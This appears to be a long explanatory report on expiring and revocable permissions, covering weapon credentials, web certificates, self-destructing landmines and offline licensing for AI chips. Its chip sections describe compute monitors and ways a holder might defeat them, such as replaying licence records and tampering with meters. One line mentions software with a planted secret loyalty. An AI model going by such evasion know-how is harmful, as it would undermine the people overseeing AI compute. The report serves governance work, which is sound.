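A device can keep measuring itself after start-up. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) notes that on Linux this requires an additional module and a suitable policy. Wegscheider and colleagues describe AutoCert, a design that seals a key so that it becomes inaccessible if the device's measured state changes after the first check. This helps only if something measures the change, and it cannot protect a key that an attacker has already copied.

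Designers could also combine sealing with scheduled self-measurement. The on-board verifier would check each measurement as the device made it and disable the arming switch if the hash was wrong. With measurements every 10 minutes, the weapon would react to a lasting intrusion within about that time instead of a day. That is still too slow for a drone that attacks 18 seconds after its link fails, and a faulty measurement could disarm a sound weapon in flight.

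Approved software may be flawed. A hash identifies a program but does not show how well it works. If the approved targeting software mistakes tractors for tanks, every drone that runs it will pass the check and make the same mistake. Software with a secret loyalty that a developer built in before approval would also pass. Only testing and inspection before approval can find such faults.

An enemy can mislead a weapon without changing its software by broadcasting false satellite navigation signals or putting out decoys. The approved program will then act on false information. One method in the review predicts an industrial controller's commands from its sensor readings and compares these predictions with the commands it gives. This can expose altered code, but it would not reveal false readings, because the predictions are based on the same readings.

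The owner of the weapon is the hardest party to guard against. Software needs updates, so someone must be able to approve new register values. That person can have the chip release the key to any program, including one that ignores the other approvers.

A stronger design would accept new values only with signatures from several approvers who do not answer to the same person. Jamming hinders this less than it hinders approval of each attack, because updates normally happen at a base, where the approvers can be reached and have time to examine the software. But when both sides keep changing their jamming methods, units will want new software within days and will press for the power to approve it themselves. If a brigade gets that power, the seal still protects its drones against enemy tampering but no longer prevents the brigade from installing whatever software it chooses.

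## Web certificates: expiry in place of an online check

The issuer of a web certificate, like the approvers of a weapon's software, may need to withdraw an approval that devices everywhere still accept. At first, browsers checked online whether a certificate had been revoked. This check failed against attackers who could block the response, and the web industry now relies increasingly on certificates that expire sooner.

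### Asking the issuer

A web certificate ties a public key to a domain name such as example.com. An organisation called a certificate authority signs it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers already hold the authorities' public keys, so they can check the signature. The website then proves that it has the private key matching the public key in the certificate.

Anyone who steals a site's private key can impersonate the site until its certificate expires. In April 2014, many site owners feared such a theft because a bug called Heartbleed might have exposed their servers' keys. They replaced their certificates and had the old ones revoked, but many of the old ones were still far from expiring because authorities then typically issued certificates that lasted several years.

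Browsers could learn of a revocation through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP):

1. The website sends the browser its certificate, which contains the address of the authority's status server.
2. The browser asks that server about the certificate.
3. The server returns a signed answer, "valid" or "revoked", which the browser may rely on for a few days.
4. The browser opens the page or shows a warning.

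The procedure has no obvious rule for what to do if step 3 never happens. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, uses the terms hard-fail and soft-fail for what weapons designers would call failing closed and failing open. Every major browser failed open, for practical reasons. Status servers were sometimes unreachable. Hotel networks often blocked them until a guest had logged in, on a page that itself needed a certificate. And if browsers had refused every certificate they couldn't check, an attacker could have taken thousands of websites offline by flooding one status server.

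### The attacker who blocks the answer

A stolen key is useful only to someone who can intercept the traffic between a user and the website. This is usually someone near the user, such as the operator of a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, or a government that controls the cables into the country. Either can also drop the browser's query to the status server, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to a seat belt that works 99 percent of the time but snaps in a crash.

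OCSP lets a website attach a recent signed answer to its certificate, which saves the browser a query. An attacker who could intercept traffic to the website but not to the status server could still keep an answer from before the revocation and attach it until it expired.

ImperialViolet makes one exception, for signed programs. Someone who emails a malicious program signed with a stolen key normally does not control the recipient's internet connection, so an online check can expose the program even if the check fails open. The check is useful when the person it should stop does not control the link. An enemy who has copied an approver's key may not control a weapon's link, but the unit holding the weapon does.

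Online checks were also slow and bad for privacy. In 2012 the median successful check took about 300 milliseconds, and each query told the authority which site a user was visiting. Chrome stopped making these checks by default in most cases. Other software continued, and ISRG's *Replacing OCSP with CRLs* notes that most of it "fails open". Let's Encrypt, ISRG's nonprofit certificate authority, switched off its own status service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason and the resources needed to run the service as another. Earlier that year, the service had handled about 340 billion queries a month.

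### Keeping the list on the device

Browser makers also tried sending out revocations in advance. From 2012, Chrome received a list of revoked certificates through its update system. An attacker could still block the updates, but had to block them continuously from the moment of revocation, whereas defeating an online check had only required blocking it during the attack.

Chrome's list covered about 35,000 of some four million revocations, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Mozilla's browser, Firefox, now stores a compressed record of all of them and updates it every 12 hours. The updates take about 300 kilobytes a day, a thousandth of what the authorities' full lists would need. Firefox looks up each certificate locally, so nobody can defeat the check by blocking an online query. Mozilla argues that the complaint that revocation doesn't work is out of date.

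A weapon could easily store such a list, since one armed force would have far fewer approvals to revoke than the whole web. But after three days of jamming the list would be three days old, and the weapon's owner would have to decide whether that was acceptable. A weapon that cannot fire once its list is 78 hours old has the same limit as one whose credential expires after 78 hours.

### Shorter lifetimes

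Expiry works without any message, and the industry now relies mainly on it. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 in three steps. Twenty-five authorities voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five authorities abstained. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that status services are unreliable at the scale of the internet, while validity periods and their enforcement are "incredibly reliable". It adds that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less trustworthy as domains change hands.

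Let's Encrypt has always issued certificates that last 90 days by default and is shortening that lifetime ahead of the industry limits, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) and *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026).

| From | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt default |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (in force in December 2026) | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
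| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Since January 2026, any website has been able to get a Let's Encrypt certificate that lasts 160 hours, a little over six days. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) explains that because revocation is unreliable, a stolen key can remain useful until the certificate expires, and a six-day certificate greatly shortens that time. Industry rules let such short-lived certificates omit revocation information. Six-day certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default because many site owners have not fully automated their renewals.

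The new rules also limit how old the information behind a certificate may be. When an authority issues a certificate, it can rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain. Let's Encrypt's *Profiles* gives the current industry limit on the age of that check as 200 days. A certificate issued on the last of those days and valid for another 200 could therefore still be in use 400 days after the check. Under the 2029 limits of 10 days for the check and 47 for the certificate, the longest gap will be 57 days.

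A weapon's credentials could hide old decisions in the same way. If a server signs a new credential every six hours because an officer consented a month ago, the credential's date doesn't show how old the consent is. Either the consent needs its own expiry date, or the officer has to sign each renewal.

### How long a refusal takes to work

Suppose that a weapon receives a new credential every r hours while it is in contact, that each credential lasts L hours, and that the weapon must keep its permission to act through an outage of J hours. In the worst case the outage begins just before a renewal is due. The weapon's credential is then already r hours old and has L − r hours left. This remainder has to cover the outage, so

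L − r ≥ J, or L ≥ J + r.

For an outage tolerance of 72 hours and renewal every 6 hours, L must be at least 72 + 6 = 78 hours.

Suppose an approver stops signing renewals. The refusal delay is 78 hours if the approver decides just after a renewal, when the weapon's credential has 78 hours left, and 72 hours if the decision comes just before the next renewal. For a refusal at a random moment, the average delay is 75 hours.

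Renewing more often helps only a little. Hourly renewal would cut the worst case from 78 hours to 73, and daily renewal would raise it to 96. No renewal schedule can bring it below the 72-hour outage tolerance.

An approver can withdraw permission by not signing the next renewal. Jamming could block a refusal sent by radio, but it can't block this, because the approver doesn't have to send anything. If using force requires valid credentials from several approvers, any one of them can end the permission this way, as long as each controls a separate signing key.

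The weapon also depends on every approver's equipment. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt temporarily stopped issuing certificates after discovering that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a required field, though no attacker was involved (*2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, Let's Encrypt, 2026). When a force sets J, it should therefore allow for both the longest jamming it expects and the time it needs to repair its own signing system.

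Website owners already make this calculation, usually in days. Let's Encrypt advises them to renew after about two-thirds of a certificate's lifetime. They would renew a 90-day certificate at day 60, which leaves 30 days to fix a failure, and a 45-day certificate at day 30, which leaves 15. Certbot, a renewal program from the digital-rights group EFF, renews the 160-hour certificates at half their lifetime, which leaves 80 hours, close to the 72 in the example. Helme (2026), in *The First Reduction in Their History*, suspects that many sites renew on a fixed 60-day schedule. Those sites will have four days to spare with a 64-day certificate, and a 45-day certificate will expire 15 days before they renew it.

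A delay of 78 hours may be tolerable if the approvers have lost confidence in a patrol boat's targeting software, but it is probably far too long if a leader is turning weapons on domestic opponents. Martial law in South Korea in December 2024 lasted about six hours, so every credential renewed that evening would still have been valid when it ended.

A force can reduce this risk by setting J separately for each posting. Weapons at a home base with cable connections could have an outage tolerance of two hours and renew their credentials every half hour, which gives a refusal delay of two and a half hours. Only weapons leaving for the front would receive 78-hour credentials. A leader planning to misuse the weapons at home would then first have to ask the approvers for the longer credentials.

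### Why a recall message cannot be counted on

Approvers could also broadcast a signed recall that cancels a credential before it expires. This would often work well. If engineers discover that the targeting software mistakes ambulances for trucks, most military units will want to receive the recall. An enemy would have to jam without interruption to block it, since a recall repeated every minute could get through in a single gap.

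A unit that wants to keep firing can block messages much more easily than a jammer can. It controls the antenna, so it can keep every message out for as long as it likes without transmitting anything. ImperialViolet describes a constant block as difficult for an attacker on the web, but it is easy for whoever holds the weapon.

A unit that cuts the link also stops receiving renewals, which would normally discourage it from doing so. But once an approver has refused, no more renewals are coming, so the unit loses nothing by cutting the link. Its credential stays valid until it expires, so the approvers must assume that a refusal could take the full 78 hours to take effect. They could require the weapon to receive a broadcast every hour before it may fire. A refusal would then take effect within about an hour, but the weapon would also be unable to fire after an hour without contact.

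Recalls are more dependable when approvers withdraw only part of a permission, because the recall can be sent with the renewal of the rest. Suppose approvers stop allowing attacks in one town but keep renewing the credential for the rest of the front. If the recall and the renewal are separate messages, the unit can accept the renewal and block the recall. Including the current list of recalls in each renewal, under the same signature, forces the unit to accept both or neither.

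### A clock the holder cannot turn back

All of this assumes that the weapon knows how much time has passed. Ordinary clock error hardly matters. A quartz clock that runs wrong by 20 parts per million gains or loses

86,400 seconds × 20 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.7 seconds a day,

or less than six seconds over the life of a 78-hour credential. Even after 90 days the error is only about two and a half minutes.

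Clock resets are much more serious. Many small computers have no battery for their clock and start from a fixed date in the past when power returns. If the credential has a start time as well as an end time, that date will fall before the start time and the weapon will reject the credential. The weapon then has to get the date from another source, and whoever supplies it can determine whether the weapon accepts the credential.

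Storing the latest recorded time in protected memory and rejecting any earlier one stops anyone from turning a weapon's clock back, but it does not show how long the weapon was switched off. If the clock resumes where it stopped, a credential with 68 hours left still has 68 hours left after a week without power. The safe rule is to treat any break in timekeeping as expiry. Under that rule, a flat battery in the field disarms a legitimate unit's weapon until it regains contact, so the clock needs its own long-lasting battery inside the protected hardware.

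If the link works in both directions at renewal, the weapon doesn't need the date. It can send a nonce, start a timer, and treat a credential that covers the nonce as valid until 78 hours after the nonce was sent. Delaying the reply only shortens the time left on the credential. The timer must still run without interruption.

Satellite navigation also supplies the time, but someone with a transmitter can imitate civilian signals and supply a false time. A disobedient unit could use an earlier date to make an expired approval appear valid. An enemy could use a later date to make valid approvals appear expired, which would disarm weapons without blocking any message from the approvers. A weapon whose own clock has kept running can resist both attacks, because the clock should be wrong by only about five seconds after 72 hours and the weapon can reject a satellite signal that differs by an hour.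 After a reset, the weapon has no time of its own to compare with the signal.

A limit doesn't have to depend on a clock. Some landmines stop working when a battery runs down, and a licence can expire after a set number of uses rather than hours.

### Military keys that work for fixed periods

Armed forces already load equipment in advance with keys that are valid only for set periods. One example is identification friend or foe, which a ship, aircraft or air-defence battery uses to check whether an approaching aircraft is on its own side. In Mode 5, the current US and NATO version, an interrogator sends an encrypted question and a transponder on the other aircraft returns an encrypted answer. Both need the key for the current period and clocks that roughly agree, but neither has to contact a headquarters. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, from the Pentagon's testing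 office, DOT&E, calls the system "cooperative", since it can identify only aircraft that answer.

General Dynamics' *KIV-78*, a specification for a Mode 5 cryptographic unit, shows how long such equipment can work alone. The unit stores up to three months of encrypted keys, supplies the time of day, and can hold its keys on battery power for at least six months. General Dynamics' *KIV-80 Miniature Adaptable Crypto datasheet* describes a smaller model for drones that also holds three months of keys.

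Military satellite navigation works in a similar way. According to a Marine Corps order, a receiver can use the encrypted GPS signal only after an operator has loaded at least one key that is currently in effect. One older handheld receiver accepted up to six weekly keys, enough for 42 days. Its operator could enter the length of the mission so that the receiver stored no more keys than the mission required.

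Expiring keys make extra work for crews. *TM 1-1520-240-10*, the US Army's manual for crews of the CH-47 helicopter, tells them to load GPS keys unless earlier ones are still valid, and then wait at least 12 minutes while the receiver validates the new ones. An expired Mode 5 key could be far more dangerous, because an aircraft that cannot answer an identification query may look hostile to its own side. Commanders therefore have good reason to load plenty of keys.

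Giving a unit a large supply of keys in advance makes the refusal delay long. Dividing three months into short key periods limits the damage if someone learns one key, but a unit that already holds every key can continue for the full three months. Similarly, loading 90 one-day approvals onto a weapon would give its approvers the same refusal delay as one 90-day approval.

Identification and navigation equipment can safely hold so many keys because it has to work with other equipment. If an enemy captures a transponder, commanders can make it give wrong answers by loading new keys into their interrogators, without having to reach the transponder. A weapon that checks its own approval doesn't depend on other equipment in this way, so changing the keys everywhere else would not stop it. The old GPS receiver's mission setting is a better model for such a weapon because it limits in advance how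 many periods the holder receives.

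## Landmines that switch themselves off

Some weapons are already authorized to kill only for a limited time, which ends without any message. Aircraft, artillery and trucks can scatter landmines over a wide area, where each explodes when a person or vehicle sets it off. Nobody can send these mines orders after they land, so the authorization covers wherever each mine lands, for as long as it stays active. American scatterable mines limit that time with a timer that detonates the mine and a battery that runs down.

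### A timer and a dying battery

The Gator, which the US Air Force drops from aircraft, releases 72 antitank and 22 antipersonnel mines from each bomb. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, quotes an Army manual on how scatterable mines work:

1. At launch, the mine receives two arming signals. One is usually physical, such as spin or acceleration. The other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct timer.
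2. A safety countdown gives the mine time to come to rest and the aircraft or truck time to leave.
3. The mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5 percent fail this test and self-destruct immediately.
4. The mine stays armed until something sets it off or its time runs out. Most systems offer settings of 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days.
5. The mine blows itself up after 80 to 100 percent of the set time. A four-hour mine may therefore explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes.
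6. If the timer fails, the battery dies within 90 to 120 days of launch.

The timer has to trigger an explosion to make the mine safe. That requires a working clock, circuit and detonator, and enough power. If any of these fails, the mine stays on the ground and may still be armed.

A mine with an electric fuze fails closed when its battery runs out, because it needs electricity to fire. This holds even if the clock is wrong or the rest of the electronics have failed. Older mines with purely mechanical fuzes have no battery, so they lack this protection and can stay dangerous for years.

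Battery life is a poor way to time a mine's deactivation, though. The battery has to outlast the longest setting in any weather, so in most conditions it will last much longer than the mission requires. The American limit of 120 days is eight times the longest setting.

The mines use no key that an enemy could copy and no time signal that an enemy could falsify, but an enemy can wait for them to expire. The unit that lays them chooses the time setting and cannot change it afterwards. If a commander regrets the decision an hour later, the only way to remove the mines early is to send people to clear them. Otherwise, the refusal delay is almost 15 days at the longest setting, and up to 120 days for a mine whose timer fails.

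Designers could put a similar battery in a drone's firing circuit and activate it at launch. Unlike the credentials that protect websites, this limit would work without a trustworthy date. But a military unit that keeps the drone could replace the battery, which hardly anyone would try with a mine in enemy territory, so the battery would have to sit inside hardware that stops working when opened. A boat that returns from each patrol would also need a new battery for each one.

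### One mine in a thousand

The legal standard comes from *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. The protocol requires both mechanisms in antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery deliver. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup included, no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

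For 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120. The two limits combine as

share of timers that fail × share of those mines in which the backup also fails ≤ 1/1,000.

If 10 percent of the timers fail, the backup may fail in at most 1 percent of the remaining mines, which is 10 out of 1,000. The backup may fail more often if the timers are more reliable. With only 100 mines left after 30 days, it could fail in 10 percent of them and the minefield would still meet the standard. The Protocol sets no limit on how many of the remaining mines can still kill between day 30 and day 120.

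These requirements cover how manufacturers design and build the mines, so a count of failures on one battlefield doesn't by itself prove a breach. They also leave out many mines. Remotely delivered antitank mines need the two mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and no percentages apply. Antipersonnel mines laid by hand don't have to expire if soldiers monitor the marked and fenced area they lie in and clear the mines before abandoning it.

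Some mines also have an anti-handling device, which sets off the charge when someone tries to move them. The Protocol prohibits a self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device can still work after the mine has deactivated. The same precaution would apply to a drone, because a second firing circuit with its own power could still fire the weapon after its expiry time.

### What the clearance teams found in Kuwait

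The Pentagon told GAO that the self-destruct mechanism was 99.99 percent reliable and the battery backup more than 99.999 percent. It based these figures on tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, after which none was still live. In 2020 officials put the chance that an antipersonnel mine would stay active beyond its set period at 6 in 1 million (The Washington Times, 2020).

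Testing 67,000 mines without a failure can't establish a failure rate as low as one in 100,000. When n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence, which here is one in 22,000. Showing a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 mines without a failure, and the result would apply only to the conditions of the test.

The Army's own 1998 manual gave a much less optimistic estimate, warning that 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. It told soldiers to treat any scatterable mines they found as unexploded ordnance.

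The largest body of field evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines. At the Pentagon's failure rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported finding 1,977 that had failed.

| Mine | Reported used in the whole war | Reported found in one sector | Found as a share of used |
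|---|---|---|---|
| Gator, antitank | 89,235 | 205 | 0.2% |
| Gator, antipersonnel | 27,535 | 841 | 3.1% |
| ADAM, antipersonnel, fired by artillery | 432 | 185 | 43% |
| RAAM, antitank, fired by artillery | 432 | 746 | more than 100% |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 | 1.7% |

The RAAM row cannot be correct as it stands, and the Department of Defense cited it in its reply to GAO as evidence that CMS had misidentified ordnance. GAO responded that the department had offered no better data. It added that the Pentagon's manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and considered its records thorough and accurate.

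The artillery figures are too doubtful to use, since either CMS confused different munitions or the armed forces fired more than they recorded. Excluding them leaves 1,046 Gators, or 0.9 percent of those reported used. This is about 90 times the Pentagon's failure rate, even though it counts failures in only one sector. Missing records can't explain all of the difference, because even if US forces had dropped their entire 1990 stock of nearly 700,000 Gator mines, 1,046 failures would be 15 times the number expected at the Pentagon's rate. That rate could be correct only if CMS misidentified nearly all of the Gators it reported.

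However, the Gator figures don't show a failure rate above the Protocol's 10 percent limit, and they are weak evidence about the batteries. CMS was still working in late 1992, long after every battery should have died, and it counted all unexploded mines, whether or not they could still fire. Its former staff told GAO that more than a year after the war they had seen what they thought were Gators explode without any apparent trigger, and they suspected the desert heat. If they were right, a mine that can no longer fire as designed can still explode and kill someone, because the explosive remains.

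GAO also obtained postwar test records showing reliability problems in eight self-destructing systems. In one test of the Volcano, a mine dispenser carried by trucks and helicopters, 66 of 564 mines failed. Many of these failures were harmless, such as the 24 mines that never armed, but one dud could have exploded. According to Army manuals, reliability also falls on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces. Bomb disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching Gator duds in case they explode late. That is the 15-day maximum self-destruct time plus a margin of about 50 percent.

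### The case for expiry and the case against it

The US government has treated expiry as the main answer to humanitarian objections to landmines. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) stated that mines which reliably self-destruct and self-deactivate "appropriately minimize humanitarian risks". It required every activated mine to self-destruct within 30 days and noted that some would do so within two hours. It set no general geographic limits and let the commanders of US forces in each region approve the mines' use.

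The argument has real force, because expiry greatly reduces the time during which anyone can step on a mine. Take 1,000 mines with a 15-day setting, and assume that 5 percent of the timers fail and that those mines stay live until day 120. If nothing sets them off earlier, the total is

950 × 15 + 50 × 120 = 20,250 mine-days.

A thousand permanent mines that stay live for 30 years produce almost 11 million mine-days, more than 500 times as many. The failures still matter, especially at short settings. With a four-hour setting, the 950 mines that work produce only about 158 mine-days, while the 50 that fail produce 6,000. Almost all of the danger then comes from broken timers, so an even shorter setting would barely reduce it.

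Campaigners also object that even a mine whose timer works perfectly can't distinguish a soldier from a child during the days it is armed. Amnesty International USA calls the weapons indiscriminate, and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines set off by their victims, with or without a timer. In the CBS News report *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*, Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warns that the timer is itself a danger, because a mine could "spontaneously detonate" near people who don't know it is there.

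That warning followed reports from the war in Iran in March 2026. Four munitions experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) identified mines photographed outside Shiraz as American BLU-91/Bs, the antitank mines in the Gator system. The mines lay about three miles from a missile site, and the experts thought they might have been meant to obstruct mobile launchers. Iranian state television reported several deaths. Common Dreams reported that one man was killed after picking up a mine that had landed near his car. US Central Command declined to comment to CBS News, which could not independently verify the images. The identification is fairly strong because the United States is the only party to the war known to have these mines, but the death toll comes from Iranian state media.

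The Pentagon compares a mine that expires with one that doesn't, and the expiring mine is clearly safer. The campaigners compare an expiring mine with laying no mine, or with using a weapon that a person aims at a target, so better timers would not settle this disagreement.

### Looser rules in 2025 and 2026

American policy has reversed several times. The Obama administration limited antipersonnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, the 2020 policy lifted that limit, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed course again in a memo that called for a new policy within 90 days, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) says the memo removes geographic restrictions and again lets regional commanders decide where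 to use "non-persistent" mines.

The 90 days ended in early March 2026. A month later, Human Rights Watch was still asking what the current policy was, in its letter to Hegseth, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026). It also asked whether US forces had warned civilians. Amended Protocol II requires a warning for remotely delivered mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit.

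Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025. By June 2026 Finland and Poland had left too, according to The Diplomatic Insight, and 162 countries remained. All five cited the threat to their security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members said the treaty does not allow this.

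Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty does not release a country from Amended Protocol II, which is a separate agreement. But a government that wants a permanent minefield along its border could use the Protocol's exception for fenced and monitored areas, so the new European mines might not expire.

### Mines that the next load replaces

Expiry limits how long each mine can kill, but people nearby still need to know where the mines are and when they expire. In 1991 the US Air Force flew more than 35 Gator mine missions without reporting or recording them, according to an Army report that GAO quotes. American units later found themselves driving through these minefields. The armed forces attributed none of their casualties to American mines, but many casualty records were too vague to rule those mines out as a cause.

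A remote switch would let a commander withdraw the approval early. Army reports after the Gulf War called for mines that soldiers could turn on and off, and the 2020 policy encouraged the services to consider buying such systems. But a switch makes the mines depend on a link again. If jamming blocks the order to turn them off, the timer and battery determine when they stop.

Expiry also doesn't prevent anyone from laying more mines. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army tested a driverless truck with a Volcano mine dispenser in May 2026. Soldiers first fired the dispenser remotely, and the truck later laid two minefields without human assistance. One load can cover about 32 acres with up to 960 mines.

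At a 15-day setting, keeping such a field active for a year would take about 25 loads, or 24,000 mines. US forces took about two million self-destructing mines to the Gulf in 1991. With regular reloading, the road would stay closed all year even if every mine expired on time. Approvers who want to limit how long the minefield lasts therefore have to control the supply of mines as well as the timer.

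## Offline licences for AI chips: permission counted in uses

Approvers who control the supply of mines can end a minefield by supplying no more. They could similarly restrain a reusable weapon by approving a fixed number of attacks instead of a period of time. Researchers have worked out how to count uses in this way for AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China, but smugglers get some through, and a smuggled chip works as well as a legal one.

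In January 2024 the think tanks CNAS (2024) and RAND described offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a current licence from a regulator. A few months later, James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) described a minimal version that manufacturers could install by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs it. Petrie wanted a version that could also be installed on chips already sold.

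### From signed licence to empty meter

Each licence is a small file containing the identity number of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal timing signal. The regulator signs the file. The chip then handles it as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is plausible and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
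3. It checks that the licence number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
4. It records the number in protected memory, then adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence, and without one it refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second, this lasts

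10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or 7.7 days of operation.

The chip needs no connection during any of these steps. An owner whose chips are cut off from the internet could email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand. The regulator stops a chip by issuing no more licences for it.

The allowance counts only running time, so an unused licence does not expire. In the minimal design, however, a power loss erases any remaining allowance on a licence in use.

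### What the hardware must already have

The design depends on three hardware features. The chip must verify its firmware, or the owner could install a version without the licence check. It must also refuse older firmware that the manufacturer signed before the check existed. Chips usually do this with a counter that can only go up. Finally, it must store its identity and the numbers of used licences in memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot easily rewrite.

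The memory is the hardest of the three to secure. An owner could replay an older signed copy of the record of used licences and then use the same licence again, so signing the record isn't enough. Petrie therefore suggests recording each used licence in fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses, so each licence would have to cover more work.

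Judging from Nvidia's product documentation, Petrie thought the H100 chip appeared to have the three features already, but the documentation did not show how much protected memory was free. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months. These were rough guesses based on public documents, without access to the chips' internal designs.

Petrie concedes that without new hardware, the system is open to physical attack. Someone with the chip might, for example, tamper with the signals that feed the meter, though several meters that check one another would make this harder. CNAS also warned that existing chip security is not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Petrie's main answer is that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is a reasonable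 defence against a smuggler who needs a whole data centre, but a weaker one against someone who needs only a few chips.

### Spreading the lock across the chip

To close this gap, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

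Each block generates a fresh nonce and accepts only a licence that covers it, which makes hoarding licences much harder than in the 2024 design. But every new licence now requires a two-way exchange with the authorizer, and the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip is switched off. For a network failure, Petrie suggests issuing licences that last for days and, in an emergency, sending the nonces and licences by satellite or carrying them on storage devices.

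Those arrangements suit a data centre better than a weapon. A drone whose crew changed its battery at the front would start with no allowance and could not get one while it was jammed. The older design, with licences stored on board, would keep working. Security blocks also create a new target, because if someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, all the chips would eventually stop. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

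A more ambitious family of designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would check what a chip is computing as well as whether it may run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funding agency ARIA, introduced the idea. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor that monitors its instructions and data and enforces agreed limits. The companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers versions built into new chips, retrofitted to existing ones or installed as firmware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls these designs "conceptual" and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel to reduce risk sooner.

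### Congress has concentrated on location

American lawmakers have so far focused on tracking chips rather than disabling them. In 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters he planned a bill that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, covers only tracking. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists acceptable methods, including on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and "ping-based" checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server at a known location.

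The bill also contains a clause stating that it does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. An offline licence is such a mechanism. The quoted words only limit what the law requires, though the Action Fund presents the clause as a ban on kill switches. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the draft as going further and prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

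The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July it was expected to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to a news item on Senator Banks's website (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Negotiations were still going on in mid-November, and Rehman expected a final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require the checks.

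Manufacturers have objected even to tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives said in private that they could track chips but never put this in writing. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate.

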